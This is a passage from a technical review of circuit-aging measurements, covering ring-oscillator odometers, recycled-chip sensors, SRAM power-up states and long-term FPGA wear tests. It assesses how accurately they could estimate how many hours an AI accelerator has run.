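When BTI and HCD both slow an oscillator, the total slowdown does not show how much each contributed. Keane, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB*, separated the two effects on a 65 nm test chip using an arrangement they call "backdrive". During stress, one oscillator drives the voltage changes in both. Its transistors age through BTI and HCD. The other oscillator's transistors go through the same voltage changes without driving them and age only through BTI. Subtracting the second oscillator's slowdown from the first's gives the part due to HCD.

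This subtraction magnifies errors. If the two oscillators have slowed by 2.0 and 1.6 percent, the HCD part is 0.4 percentage points. A 0.05-point error in either reading then changes the HCD part by 12.5 percent and, if the time exponent is 0.5, the estimated hours by about 27 percent.

Keane, Zhang and Kim (2011), in *An Array-Based Odometer System for Statistically Significant Circuit Aging Characterization*, measured how much wear varies across an array of oscillators, also at 65 nm. An oscillator's original frequency did not predict how much it would slow, so an inspector could not use it to correct for differences in wear. The spread in slowdown between oscillators increased with stress, but more slowly than the average slowdown. The Poisson model of defects would predict this, since an older transistor has more active defects to average over. Old chips should therefore need fewer oscillators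 than young ones for the same relative accuracy.

The array could resolve changes as small as 0.07 percent, which is 3.5 percent of a 2 percent shift. At n = 0.2, an error that size would put the estimated hours off by about 19 percent. *An All BTI (N-PBTI, N-NBTI, P-PBTI, P-NBTI) Odometer* reports a resolution of 0.01 percent using three reference oscillators, which would reduce the error to about 2.5 percent. *A revolving reference odometer circuit for BTI-induced frequency fluctuation measurements* describes how the Minnesota researchers also limited wear in the reference itself, by switching among several fresh references so that none runs for long.

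Resolution is therefore not the main obstacle to estimating hours. All these odometers measured shifts under stress that the experimenters had applied. Keane and Kim wanted to build them into processors so that clock speed and voltage could be adjusted as the chips wore, which does not require knowing how many hours a chip has run.

### Sensors for recycled chips

Sensors for recycled chips use a similar pair of oscillators to check whether a chip has been used. A buyer measures the difference between the reference and stressed oscillators and rejects the chip if it exceeds a threshold. In *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014) tested sensors of this kind on 90 nm chips, using statistics to separate wear from temperature and process variation. They also proposed counters that store usage in permanent memory. The oscillator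 sensors could detect only chips that had been used for at least a month.

Guin, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Low-cost on-chip structures for combating die and IC recycling*, proposed a design that wears faster and can detect as little as three days of use. While the chip is working, the sensor holds the inverter inputs of its stressed oscillator low, which stops the oscillation and keeps every p-type transistor under constant BTI stress. It also cuts power to the reference oscillator. The sensor ages the same way whether the chip is busy or idle, so it records powered hours.

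Shakya, Guin and colleagues (2015), in *Performance Optimization for On-Chip Sensors to Detect Recycled ICs*, simulated this sensor in 1,000 chips of a 90 nm design after ten hours of use. With one pair of oscillators per chip, and a threshold that made the manufacturer discard about 2 percent of its new chips, the sensor missed 38 percent of the used ones. They then simulated chips with several pairs. The manufacturer would measure every pair at the factory and permanently select the one whose initial difference was just below the threshold. Two pairs reduced the misses to 4.6 percent, and four to 0.3 percent. This selection makes all chips start from nearly the same difference, so the buyer does not need a record for each chip.

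The same simulation gives an idea of how accurately one unselected pair would measure hours of use. The miss rates imply that ten hours of use changed the average difference by about 3.4 MHz. When the pairs were new, their differences had a standard deviation of about 1.4 MHz. If wear continued at n = 0.2, the average change would reach about 15.5 MHz after 20,000 hours. A chip whose initial difference was one standard deviation from the average would then appear to have run 55 percent more hours or 38 percent fewer than it had.

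Averaging 100 pairs would reduce this error to about 5 percent. In the largest design that Shakya and colleagues considered, which had 780,000 logic gates, 100 pairs would take up 1.4 percent of the gates. An accelerator is far larger, so the pairs would take up a negligible share of its area.

In *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current*, Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues simulated 22 nm oscillators and compared two signs of wear: frequency and discharge time, which is how long an oscillator's internal voltage takes to leak away after the oscillator switches off. Wear raises the threshold voltage, which reduces leakage and lengthens the discharge time. After 15 simulated days at 25 °C, the discharge time had risen by 14.7 percent and the frequency had fallen by 5.0 percent. The larger change makes discharge time better for detecting brief use,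 but not necessarily for measuring how long a chip has run.

But between two and three years, both signals grew by about 13 percent. Discharge time was also more sensitive to heat. In the simulation, it rose by 60 percent over three years at 25 °C and by 59 percent over three months at 75 °C. Frequency took between six months and a year at 75 °C to change as much as it did in three years at 25 °C. An inspector unsure of a chip's temperature would therefore do better to measure frequency.

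### Reference oscillators and stored readings

An odometer's baseline can be either a protected reference oscillator or a reading that the manufacturer takes and stores before sale.

A reference oscillator shares the chip's temperature and supply voltage during the reading, but it has to stay unworn. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues consider on-chip references vulnerable, because an attacker can deliberately wear the reference until the difference almost disappears. Under the power law, much of the shift happens early, so this attack takes relatively little running time. Suppose a chip has run for 20,000 hours, and the prover has also run its reference for 200 hours under the same stress. At n = 0.2 and without recovery, the reference has 40 percent of the stressed oscillator's shift, and the remaining difference corresponds to only about 1,600 hours of use.

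A stored reading removes the effect of process variation, but the tester must then correct for temperature and voltage. Alnuayri and colleagues combine the two approaches in a sensor that keeps a reference oscillator switched off and stores its first reading on the chip, together with the supply voltage and temperature. In a dispute between a prover and a verifier, the stored value would need protection too. A copy that the manufacturer keeps or signs would be more reliable than one stored only on a chip the prover owns.

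Both approaches require action before the chip enters service. Alnuayri and colleagues point out that modern chips already contain ring oscillators for monitoring the manufacturing process, so a maker might not need to add new ones. The maker would still need to have recorded their original frequencies and to let the verifier read them.

### imec's two kinds of monitor

In 2022, Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues at imec proposed an odometer designed to estimate how long a chip has run, not just whether it has been used (*A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*). It combines several oscillators that respond differently to the same history. An ordinary oscillator runs all the time. Another has its loop held open, so it does not oscillate and wears only through BTI. A third has extra capacitance between its stages, which increases the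 switching current and therefore HCD. Separate monitors, deliberately worn at the factory, would reveal attempts to erase wear with heat.

The researchers built a 28 nm array of 51-stage oscillators with a normal supply voltage of 0.9 V. They stressed the oscillators at 1.8 to 2.4 V for a total of 3,000 seconds, in steps that began at 60 milliseconds and grew longer. After each step, they returned the supply to 0.9 V and tracked the recovery.

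In one disappointing result from the array, ordinary oscillators wore because of BTI even when they were oscillating. In *Improving the Tamper-Aware Odometer Concept by Enhancing Dynamic Stress Operation* (2023), Diaz Fortuny, Sangani and colleagues worked on increasing the stress from oscillation. By 2024, the team had designed a separate monitor called "True-HCD".

The True-HCD monitor is a ring of 23 inverters with extra switches between them. During stress, the switches hold the points between the inverters at a fixed voltage, so a steady current flows through all the n-type or all the p-type transistors. Because the monitor can be stressed continuously instead of only during the brief moments of switching, it collects hot-carrier wear far faster than the circuits around it.

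Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues compared the two designs on a newer 28 nm chip, which holds more than 600 monitors in one square millimetre. After 50 minutes at 2.4 V, the ordinary oscillators had slowed by about 40 percent and the True-HCD monitors by about 95 percent. After the same time at the normal 0.9 V, the True-HCD monitors had slowed by about 0.2 percent, which is ten times the smallest change the original silicon odometer could detect.

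### Idle and busy hours

Estimating training compute requires knowing how many hours a chip spent computing, but imec's data suggest that an ordinary ring oscillator mostly records how many hours it was powered. Imec researchers compared static stress, with the loop open so that the circuit did not oscillate, to dynamic stress, with the oscillator running. The two produced similar shifts over most of the range from 1.4 to 2.4 V. In the middle of that range, the oscillating monitors wore slightly less because switching interrupts BTI stress.

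Hot-carrier degradation became visible only under stress above about 2.1 V that lasted more than about 100 seconds. In the 2022 tests at 2.4 V, oscillating monitors slowed by about 40 percent and static ones by about 30 percent. Accelerators run their logic at far lower voltages. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues conclude that ordinary oscillators will hardly ever show meaningful hot-carrier degradation in service. If so, an inspector could not use one to tell whether a chip had trained a model for a year or sat idle at the same voltage and temperature.

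These tests may understate the role of HCD over longer periods, because HCD grows faster with time than BTI does. If HCD has an exponent of 0.5 and BTI has an exponent of 0.2, the ratio of HCD to BTI would rise about 17-fold between 3,000 seconds and 10,000 hours, a 12,000-fold increase in time. An HCD shift 1 percent as large as the BTI shift, too small to notice in the laboratory, would become 17 percent as large. The FinFETs in recent accelerators might also behave differently from imec's 28 nm transistors.

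The HCD monitors in imec's 2022 proposal are connected to the supply of the chip's core logic, so they wear whenever it is on, even when the chip is not computing. To record computing hours, a designer would have to apply the stress only while the arithmetic units were working. A second monitor, stressed whenever the chip had power, could record total powered hours, and comparing the two would give the share of time the chip was busy.

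### Solving two readings for time and voltage

Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues propose "triangulation" to tell a long run at low voltage from a short one at high voltage. They would measure BTI and HCD separately, then find the one combination of time and operating conditions that explains both.

A chip that ran for 10,000 hours at 0.90 V and one that ran for 6,400 hours at 0.92 V, both at 60 °C, have the same BTI shift, as the previous section's table showed. If HCD has a time exponent of 0.5 and a voltage exponent of 6, roughly the value that Xie and colleagues' simulation implies for n-type transistors, the second chip would have about 9 percent less HCD than the first, so an accurate HCD reading would tell them apart.

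If both kinds of wear follow the power law, the calculation needs only two equations. Write S for a frequency shift, A for its constant at a known temperature, and use the subscripts B for BTI and H for HCD:

ln(S_B/A_B) = g_B ln V + n_B ln t

ln(S_H/A_H) = g_H ln V + n_H ln t

Eliminating the voltage gives

ln t = [g_H ln(S_B/A_B) − g_B ln(S_H/A_H)] ÷ (n_B g_H − n_H g_B)

The denominator determines how much reading errors change the estimated hours. With n_B = 0.2, g_B = 4, n_H = 0.5 and g_H = 6, it is −0.8. Reading the BTI shift 5 percent too high then makes the estimated hours 31 percent too low, and reading the HCD shift 5 percent too high makes them 28 percent too high. If the inspector already knew the voltage and used HCD alone, the same 5 percent error would change the hours by only 10 percent, so triangulating without the voltage requires more accurate readings.

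If the HCD exponent were 0.3, the low end of the published range, the denominator would be zero. Time and voltage would then affect both monitors in the same proportions, so the two readings could not determine a unique time and voltage. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their two signals might not differ enough for an accurate result, so they developed a stronger HCD monitor.

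The inspector can also solve for only two unknowns with two readings. The equations above assume that the inspector knows the temperature. If the prover's voltage settings were on record, the inspector could solve for temperature instead. Solving for time, voltage and temperature together would require a third monitor that responds differently from the first two, and if the monitor's switching activity were also uncertain, the inspector would need a fourth.

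Real chips also change voltage, but the calculation returns only one voltage. Suppose a chip spends half of its powered hours idle at 0.80 V and half computing at 0.95 V, and its monitors stay under stress throughout. With the same constants and no recovery, perfect readings of both monitors would give a voltage of 0.94 V and only 64 percent of the true powered hours. The idle hours cause little wear, so the estimate falls between the computing hours and the total powered hours. A verifier could correct for this with a record of how long the chip spent at each voltage, but the prover would have to supply that record.

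### Overclocking and a single-oscillator design

Operators can make a chip run faster by raising its voltage and clock speed beyond their normal limits. In *Demonstration of Chip Overclock Detection by Employing Tamper-Aware Odometer Technology*, Diaz Fortuny, Saraza Canflanca and colleagues (2024) used imec's odometer to detect this practice rather than to measure hours of use.

If a chip ran at 5 percent above the voltage that the inspector assumes, the constants used above would give an estimate of 2.7 times the true hours from BTI and 1.8 times from HCD. As in triangulation, the disagreement between the two estimates would reveal that the assumed voltage was wrong. This matters for compute accounting because an overclocked chip does more operations per hour and also wears faster.

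*A Ring-Oscillator-based Odometer to Unveil the Actual IC Usage Time* (de los Santos-Prieto, Diaz Fortuny and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that gets information about two wear mechanisms from one oscillator. Using separate monitors takes up space and requires several readings. The design exploits the uneven stress that the mechanisms put on the circuit. It adds a new frequency divider whose behaviour depends on the duty cycle, the share of each cycle that a signal spends at its high voltage, so the oscillator can supply information besides its frequency. The researchers present the design as a way to find a circuit's actual usage time and operating conditions, but their abstract gives no error in hours.

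### From laboratory stress to years of use

The studies differ in how close they come to an estimate of hours.

| Study | Chip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Silicon odometer* | 130 nm test chip | Measured a shift |
| Keane and colleagues, 2010 | 65 nm test chip | Measured BTI and HCD shifts separately |
| Keane and colleagues, 2011 | 65 nm test chip | Measured the spread of shifts |
| Zhang and Tehranipoor | 90 nm test chips and simulation | Distinguished used chips from new ones |
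| Shakya and colleagues | 90 nm simulation | Distinguished used chips from new ones |
| Alnuayri and colleagues | 22 nm simulation | Calculated shifts for known ages |
| Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues, 2022 | 28 nm test chip | Measured shifts, proposed solving for hours |
| Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues, 2024 | 28 nm test chip | Measured shifts, proposed estimating age |
| de los Santos-Prieto and colleagues | New circuit design | Proposed recovering usage time |

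In none of these tests did anyone estimate the running time of a chip whose history they did not know. A simple way to test this would be for one team to run a set of odometers for different times, voltages and temperatures, and for another to estimate the hours from the readings alone. Researchers have come closer with memory chips. In *Fortifying the NAND Flash Supply Chain with Innovative Security Primitives*, Buddhanoy and Ray (2024) report that their method accurately predicts how many times a block of flash memory has been written and erased. But each write-and-erase cycle causes a fairly standard amount of wear, while the wear from an hour of computing depends on the chip's temperature and voltage.

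Even if a blind test at high voltage succeeded, its results would still have to be extrapolated to normal use. The 2022 imec data go no lower than 1.8 V, twice the normal supply. If the true voltage exponent differs by one from the fitted value, the predicted shift at 0.9 V changes by a factor of two. With a time exponent of n = 0.2, this changes the estimated hours by a factor of 32.

The newer array reduces this gap. Its ordinary oscillators wore measurably at 1.0 V, and when extrapolating from there to 0.9 V, an error of one in the voltage exponent changes the estimated hours by 69 percent. The True-HCD monitors wore measurably at 0.9 V, so they require no voltage extrapolation.

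The measurements still have to be extrapolated to longer times. If the True-HCD monitor's 0.2 percent shift after 3,000 seconds grows as a power of time, it will reach about 3 percent after 10,000 hours with an exponent of 0.3, and about 22 percent with an exponent of 0.5. An exponent of 0.7 would give more than 100 percent, which is impossible, so the growth would have to slow at some point. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues extrapolate even further, from less than three hours of measurements to ten years, in their proposal to estimate a chip's age from the slow recovery of deliberately worn monitors.

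## Tests on chips that have no built-in wear monitor

The accelerators already in data centres may not have a built-in wear monitor that an inspector can read. Buyers of second-hand electronics have the same problem. When Williams, Lind and colleagues wrote *Silicon Dating* (2020), they knew of no systems with hardware for detecting ageing. According to *Detection of Fraudulently Recycled Integrated Circuits* (Dimopoulos, 2025), the only accepted way to detect recycled chips is still physical inspection, in which an expert looks for worn pins, old solder and rubbed-out markings. These signs show that someone once mounted the chip on a board, but not how long it ran.

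Researchers have looked for better evidence in parts that ordinary chips already have, such as their logic, memory and external connections. Most of the resulting tests only distinguish used chips from new ones.

### Delays in FPGAs

FPGAs are the easiest ordinary chips to test, because an inspector can program ring oscillators into them, take a reading and then reload the original design. Their logic consists mainly of lookup tables, small memories that store the output for each combination of inputs. A signal can take many paths through a lookup table, and a typical design uses some paths much more than others.

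In *Recycled FPGA Detection Using Exhaustive LUT Path Delay Characterization and Voltage Scaling*, Alam, Tehranipoor and Forte (2019) programmed 350 oscillators into 45 nm FPGAs, covering every path through 97 percent of the lookup tables. They ran example circuits on some of the chips at 1.6 V and 125 °C for 4 to 16 hours, which they equate to 23 to 92 days of normal use. They trained a classifier to recognize new chips using 15 unused samples.

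The classifier recognised every unused chip but missed every chip stressed for 4 hours. With the supply set to 1.3 V for the test, it detected more than 80 percent of the chips stressed for 12 hours. On older 90 nm FPGAs, it detected two out of five chips after 8 hours of stress and four out of five after 12.

Alam and colleagues found that the classifier detected stressed chips more often at higher supply voltages. It detected 69 percent of the chips with 16 hours of stress at 1.10 V, 90 percent at the normal 1.20 V, and 95 percent at 1.25 V. Wear slows a circuit more at low voltage, which should make it easier to detect, but small fluctuations in the supply also have a larger effect, and in this test they outweighed the gain. An inspector with a steadier supply might get a different result.

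The classifier also needs retraining for each production lot, because the manufacturing process drifts. An inspector using this method on accelerators would need unused chips from the same lot as the ones under inspection, and unused chips may be hard to find once that chip model is out of production.

### Why differences between new chips hide short use

In an earlier paper, *Recycled FPGA Detection Using Exhaustive LUT Path Delay Characterization*, Alam, Tehranipoor and Forte simulated 90 chips with three designs of lookup table. New oscillators using one path averaged 69.6 MHz, with a standard deviation of 0.4 MHz (0.6 percent). Wear slowed that path by 1.0 percent on average. About 6 percent of new oscillators would be at least that slow, so a single reading at the worn average would be weak evidence of use. Another path in the same lookup table slowed by 8.7 percent, far beyond the range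 of new oscillators.

After two hours of simulated use, the classifier missed most of the worn chips. After one day, the researchers put the probability of detection at 86 to 89 percent for two of the designs. Such short use is detectable only because chips wear fastest at the start. If a chip slows by 2 percent in 10,000 hours and the time exponent is n = 0.2, it slows by 0.6 percent on its first day.

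Taking many readings averages out the random differences between neighbouring transistors, but not differences that affect a whole chip. Suppose 10,000 hours of use has slowed a chip by 2 percent, and the inspector knows only the average speed of new chips. If the chip started 1 percent faster than average, it appears to have slowed by only 1 percent, and at n = 0.2 the inspector would estimate about 310 hours of use. If it started 1 percent slower than average, it appears to have slowed by 3 percent, and the estimate would be about 76,000 hours, or more than eight years.

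The same problem affects other electrical measurements. Williams and colleagues report that the best earlier non-destructive test of this kind for recycled microcontrollers classified only 19.2 percent of them correctly.

### Comparing two parts of one chip

One solution is to use a lightly worn part of the chip as the reference for a heavily worn part. Write the delay of a path as c × d × (1 + w), where d is the delay the designers intended, c is a factor for the overall speed of the chip, and w is the fraction by which wear has slowed the path. For two paths A and B with the same intended delay, the ratio is

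(1 + w_A)/(1 + w_B) ≈ 1 + w_A − w_B

The factor c cancels, so a chip that was slow when new no longer looks old. Two of the paths in Alam and colleagues' simulated lookup tables had average frequencies within 0.01 MHz of each other when new and 5.4 MHz apart after wear.

Some random mismatch between the two paths remains, so the inspector has to average over many such pairs. If random variation gives each path's delay a standard deviation of 10 picoseconds, the average of 1,000 independent paths has a standard deviation of 0.3 picoseconds, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.45 picoseconds. Real paths share gates and wires, so averaging will help somewhat less.

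*Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (Vakil, Niknia and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to ordinary logic. Vakil and colleagues simulated a design's activity to predict which paths would wear most and least. A tester would then raise the clock speed until each path failed, which gives its delay. The tester cannot compare these delays directly with the designers' timing model, because foundries keep adjusting their process after the design is finished. Vakil and colleagues therefore trained a correction to the model on the paths expected to wear most in the chip under test, and applied it to those expected to wear least. The correction fits both groups in a new chip, but in a used chip it predicts delays that are too long for the least worn paths, and the size of this error indicates wear.

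In simulations of five 32 nm circuits at 125 °C, the method detected use in all five after one month. In one, the difference was 12.4 picoseconds, just above the detection threshold of 10. Vakil and colleagues represented process variation by using different input patterns for the timing model and the wear, so tests on real chips could give worse results.

Chowdhury, Guin and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Operational Age of an Integrated Circuit*, compare supply currents instead of delays. Even when nothing in it is switching, a chip draws a small leakage current, which falls with wear. Different input patterns draw leakage from different transistors. Chowdhury and colleagues choose one pattern for which the current depends mainly on heavily worn p-type transistors, and another for which it depends mainly on lightly worn ones. If the two currents are I₁ and I₂, the signal is

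ΔI = (I₂ − I₁)/(I₂ + I₁)

The tester applies the patterns in quick succession, so temperature affects both currents similarly and its effect largely cancels.

In one simulated circuit, six months of use reduced I₁ by 22 percent and I₂ by 17 percent. I₁ alone would be a poor test, because it ranged from 22 to 54 nanoamperes in new chips, depending on the process. A leaky chip still drew 35 nanoamperes after six months, more than a typical new one. ΔI was 3.2 to 3.5 percent in every new version of the circuit and 5.9 to 6.4 percent after six months. The method distinguished six months of use from none in all eight circuits tested. All these results come from simulations of small 32 nm circuits, and tests on real hardware were only planned.

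### Memory cells at power-on

Processors store data close to their logic in static random-access memory (SRAM). Each SRAM cell is a pair of inverters connected in a loop, which settles at either 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the inverter whose p-type transistor has the lower threshold voltage usually pulls its output high first, and this sets the cell's value. Slight manufacturing differences between the transistors therefore make most cells return to their own usual value at every power-up. Across a whole memory, about half the cells start as 1.

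While a memory cell holds a value, BTI wears down whichever of its two p-type transistors is on. This makes the cell more likely to power up with the opposite value. In five typical programs that Williams and colleagues examined, the average bit was 1 only 23 percent of the time. After long use, more cells should therefore power up as 1, and a tester can count them.

Williams and colleagues tried this on microcontrollers with 512 bytes of SRAM. They measured 18 new chips, then ran a program on each of five chips at 4.75 V and 80 °C for 156 hours, which they equate to about five years of normal use. To test their classifier on a larger sample, they used these measurements to simulate 1,000 new chips and 1,000 used ones. The classifier was right for 84.1 percent of the simulated chips without information about which program had run, and for 92.0 percent with it, compared with 50 percent for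 guessing. After the equivalent of about five months of use, the figures were 72.9 and 82.8 percent. The researchers estimate that a chip needs at least a month of use before the method beats guessing.

The "five years" figure depends on an acceleration formula with a time exponent of 0.25. With an exponent of 0.2 and the other constants unchanged, the same 156 hours would correspond to about 20 years.

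Process variation strongly affected accuracy. When Williams and colleagues chose new chips with about twice the original spread, accuracy without knowledge of the software fell from 84.1 to 68.4 percent. With a more uniform set, it rose to 97.3 percent. Larger memories might be more uniform because they average over more cells. The share of cells starting as 1 had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across the 512-byte chips, but only 0.05 points across six microcontrollers of another model with 64 kilobytes of memory.

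Accuracy also depends on what the memory holds. It fell to between 64 and 70 percent when a program filled the memory with English text, which has a more even mix of 0s and 1s. A cell that spends equal time at 0 and 1 wears evenly on both sides, so its starting value hardly changes however long the chip runs.

With a record from when the chip was new, a tester can concentrate on the most informative cells. In *A Zero-cost Approach to Detect Recycled SoC Chips Using Embedded SRAM*, Guo, Rahman and colleagues chose cells whose starting value changed when they heated the new memory, since heat and wear shift thresholds in similar ways. They tested four memory chips on FPGA boards before and after five-hour periods of stress at 80 °C and raised voltage. With about 100 to 1,000 selected cells per chip, they mistook almost none of the stressed memories for new ones. When they relaxed the selection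 to include nearly 14,000 cells, they accepted 98 percent of the readings from one stressed memory as new.

*A Zero-Cost Detection Approach for Recycled ICs using Scan Architecture* (Wang, Guin and Singh) describes a test that needs neither a stored record nor new chips for comparison. The test looks for wear in flip-flops, the one-bit stores that hold a circuit's state between clock cycles. Manufacturers usually connect flip-flops into scan chains, which let a tester load and read them one after another. The tester feeds in random patterns to find one group of flip-flops that is nearly always 0 and another that is nearly always 1, then compares how often each group starts as 1 at power-on. In a simulation of three months of use, 21.5 percent of flip-flops that had always held 0 started as 1, compared with 4.3 percent of those that had always held 1. In new chips, the two groups should differ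 by less than about 2 percentage points.

### Input and output pads

Signals enter and leave a chip through pads, which contain diodes that protect the chip from static electricity. In *IC age estimation methodology using IO pad protection diodes* (2021), Kalanadhabhatta, Dutt and colleagues infer wear in the input and output circuits from the voltage drop across these diodes. They report that they can detect one day of use and, after stressing a chip for five days, estimate ages from one month to five years with 95 percent accuracy. In the abstract, they do not define this accuracy or say whether it comes from real chips. If it means a typical error of 5 percent, the method would date a five-year-old chip to within about three months, far better than any other reported result for ordinary chips.

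The five days of added stress may work by revealing how fast the chip is still wearing. New chips slow down faster under stress than worn ones, and Alam and colleagues mention an earlier FPGA test that relied on this difference. Under the power law, the rate of wear is proportional to t^(n−1). At n = 0.2, a 5 percent error in the rate changes the estimated hours by only about 6 percent, compared with 28 percent for the same error in the total shift. The inspector also needs to know only how fast new chips wear under the same stress, not the chip's original speed.

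However, the change is tiny. If a chip slowed by 2 percent in its first 10,000 hours, five more days under the same conditions would slow it by only another 0.005 percent. Stress equivalent to another 10,000 hours would slow it by a further 0.3 percent, which is much easier to measure, but would add about 14 months of wear to the prover's chip. Any BTI that reversed while a chip was off also returns quickly under stress, so a chip that has been off would at first wear like a younger one.

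### From "used" to a number of hours

Of these researchers, only Kalanadhabhatta and colleagues report how accurately they can estimate a chip's age. The table summarises the other tests, which distinguish used chips from new ones.

| Study | Evidence | What the tester needs | Shortest use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues, 2019 | Real FPGAs, 90 cases | 10 to 15 new chips | About 46 days in some chips, 70 days in most |
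| Alam and colleagues, earlier paper | 90 simulated FPGAs | 15 new chips | One day |
| Vakil and colleagues | Five simulated circuits | Design files | One month |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Eight simulated circuits | Design files | Six months |
| Williams and colleagues | 18 new and five used microcontrollers | Typical values for new chips | About one month |
| Guo and colleagues | Four memory chips | A record of each chip when new | Five hours of accelerated stress |
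| Wang, Guin and Singh | Simulated flip-flops | Scan access | Three months |

Alam et al. suggested extending their classifier to estimate how much a chip has been used, but did not try it. Vakil et al. and Chowdhury et al. each calculated their signals at several ages, which gives an idea of how well these signals could measure time.

The path-delay signal depends heavily on the circuit design. A difference of about 39 picoseconds corresponded to three months of use in one of Vakil and colleagues' circuits, eight months in another and twelve in a third. An inspector could account for this by calibrating on the right design, but even within one design the signal did not always rise with age. In one circuit, it was 49.4 picoseconds after six months, fell to 45.4 after seven and rose to 49.2 after nine. Errors in the learned timing correction probably explain some of these changes.

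Supply current has a similar problem. In four of Chowdhury and colleagues' eight circuits, the range of ΔI across process variations after six months overlapped with the range after twelve. In one of the four, a typical chip's ΔI rose by 1.40 percentage points in the first six months but only 0.19 in the next six, less than the 0.45-point spread between process variations at twelve months.

The microcontroller results allow a rough estimate of the error in judging a chip's age from its SRAM. When the memory held the same value for the equivalent of five years, the share of cells starting as 1 changed by 8.8 percentage points. Williams and colleagues found that wear was roughly logarithmic in time, with over 60 percent of the change in their classifier's score coming in the first 4.6 months. If the share of 1s followed the same course, a chip whose share was one standard deviation too high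 when new would appear about three times as old as it was. The 64-kilobyte chips varied much less when new, so with the same amount of wear the error would be only about 4 percent.

Even then, the inspector would need to know how much of the time each part of the chip had been under stress, because comparing the two parts removes the unknown starting speed but not the effect of their different histories. Suppose the inspector believes that the heavily used transistors were under stress 90 percent of the time and the lightly used ones 10 percent, when the true figures were 80 and 20 percent. If BTI varies with the duty factor to the power 0.35, as in the compact model described earlier, the difference in wear is 31 percent smaller than the inspector expects. With a time exponent of n = 0.2, the estimated hours would be 15 percent of the actual hours.

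As with odometers, the estimate would also depend on temperature and voltage. Because the signals come largely from BTI, the estimate would be closer to the hours the chip was powered on than to the hours it spent computing.

### Reading the signals on a GPU

An inspector could not repeat the FPGA tests directly on a data-centre GPU, because the GPU's owner cannot rewire its logic into oscillators. Most of the other methods would need the manufacturer's help.

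SRAM is promising because a large GPU has tens of megabytes of it. The inspector would have to cut the power completely, restore it and read the memory before anything wrote to it. Start-up code normally initialises memory first, and data-centre GPUs generally accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The manufacturer would therefore have to supply special firmware and possibly a way around any hardware that clears the memory. The firmware could limit its report to the number of cells in each block that started as 1. If it also reported some of the most stable cells, which Guo and colleagues propose using to identify a chip, the inspector could check that the readings came from the right GPU.

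GPU memory may hold a more even mix of 0s and 1s than the microcontrollers did. Model weights are usually floating-point numbers, and their least significant bits are close to random. The bits that encode a number's size are more predictable because most weights are small. Comparing cells that hold these two kinds of bits might reveal wear, but the manufacturer would have to disclose where the hardware stores each bit, and the prover would have to say what number formats it used.

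Manufacturers use scan chains to test chips before sale, but often lock the chains afterwards because they expose the data inside the chip. For the flip-flop method, the manufacturer would have to unlock the chains and let the inspector hold the clock still at power-on. The prover would want to clear any confidential data first. Path-delay and supply-current tests also require knowing which transistors wear most, and that information comes from closely guarded design files. The manufacturer could do that analysis itself and release only the test patterns. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that their two-pattern test could become part of a chip's specification.

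An inspector could measure a GPU's total supply current at the board, but would need the manufacturer's test mode to stop the logic in a chosen state. The circuits that Chowdhury and colleagues simulated all drew less than a microampere, and a GPU leaks far more. The researchers acknowledge that small changes are hard to detect in the combined current of a very large circuit, although adding up the wear of many gates might help.

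Testing input and output pads requires the least cooperation from the manufacturer, because they connect to the outside of the chip. But many of a data-centre GPU's pads lead to memory inside the same package, and the rest connect to a circuit board. The inspector would need suitable test points or have to remove the GPU from its board, which could damage it.

The manufacturer's production records might be more useful than any of these kinds of access. Vakil and colleagues note that test facilities usually measure a new chip's leakage current, maximum frequency and minimum working voltage before shipping it. If a GPU maker has kept these figures for each serial number, an inspector could repeat the measurements under the same test conditions and calculate how much each figure had changed.

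GPUs may also contain lightly worn circuits that an inspector could compare with the used ones. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with at most 132 of the 144 processor blocks on its die enabled. If the disabled blocks have had no voltage across their transistors, they should have worn much less than their neighbours, which have the same design. The manufacturer would have to make the disabled blocks testable again, and some may be disabled because they are faulty. But the inspector would not have to guess how the two blocks being compared had shared the work, because one of them would never have run.

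## Measurements over months and years, and from chips in service

Most laboratory tests compress years of wear into hours or days by raising the voltage and temperature, whereas an accelerator in a data centre wears over years at close to its normal voltage. A few research groups have run chips long enough to measure this slower wear, and some have taken readings from machines in service. As in the short tests, the chips slowed quickly at first and then ever more gradually, but the constants an inspector would need match those from the short tests less well.

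### Months at moderate stress

*Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA* explains that long tests are rare because measuring single transistors ties up expensive equipment. Most such tests last less than three hours, some at almost three times the normal voltage. They produce about as much wear as models predict for three years of use, but such strong stress may cause kinds of damage that normal use does not.

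The two researchers, at the University of Bordeaux, instead ran nine FPGAs, each with 567 ring oscillators, for 8,000 hours, or 11 months. Each chip ran at a different combination of temperature, from 25 to 115 °C, and supply voltage, from the normal 0.85 V to about 1.1 V. By the end, the oscillators had slowed by at most about 1 percent, and by about 0.2 percent at 25 °C and normal voltage.

The equipment could detect a change of 0.009 percent, which is 4.5 percent of that 0.2 percent shift. Because the time exponent was about 0.25, an error of this size would change the estimated hours by 19 percent. The researchers also fitted a formula for wear to their data, and its predictions came within 10 percent of the measured changes in delay. An inspector using a formula that was 10 percent off could estimate the hours as 46 percent too high or 34 percent too low. These errors apply when temperature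 and voltage are tightly controlled and fully recorded.

Heat mattered more than in many shorter tests, with a fitted activation energy of about 0.27 eV. If a chip ran at 65 °C and the inspector assumed 60 °C, the inspector would overestimate its hours by about 76 percent, compared with 29 percent for the 0.1 eV used in earlier examples.

The Bordeaux test also provides evidence on whether wear can distinguish computing from idling. Between readings, the researchers fed some oscillators a constant signal and others a signal that switched up to 1.5 billion times a second. The constant signal caused more wear. Among the fast-switching signals, the rate made little difference, which suggests that HCD contributed little. An idle circuit that holds the same values for months could therefore wear more than a busy one at the same temperature and voltage. However, a busy chip usually runs hotter,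 which would increase its wear.

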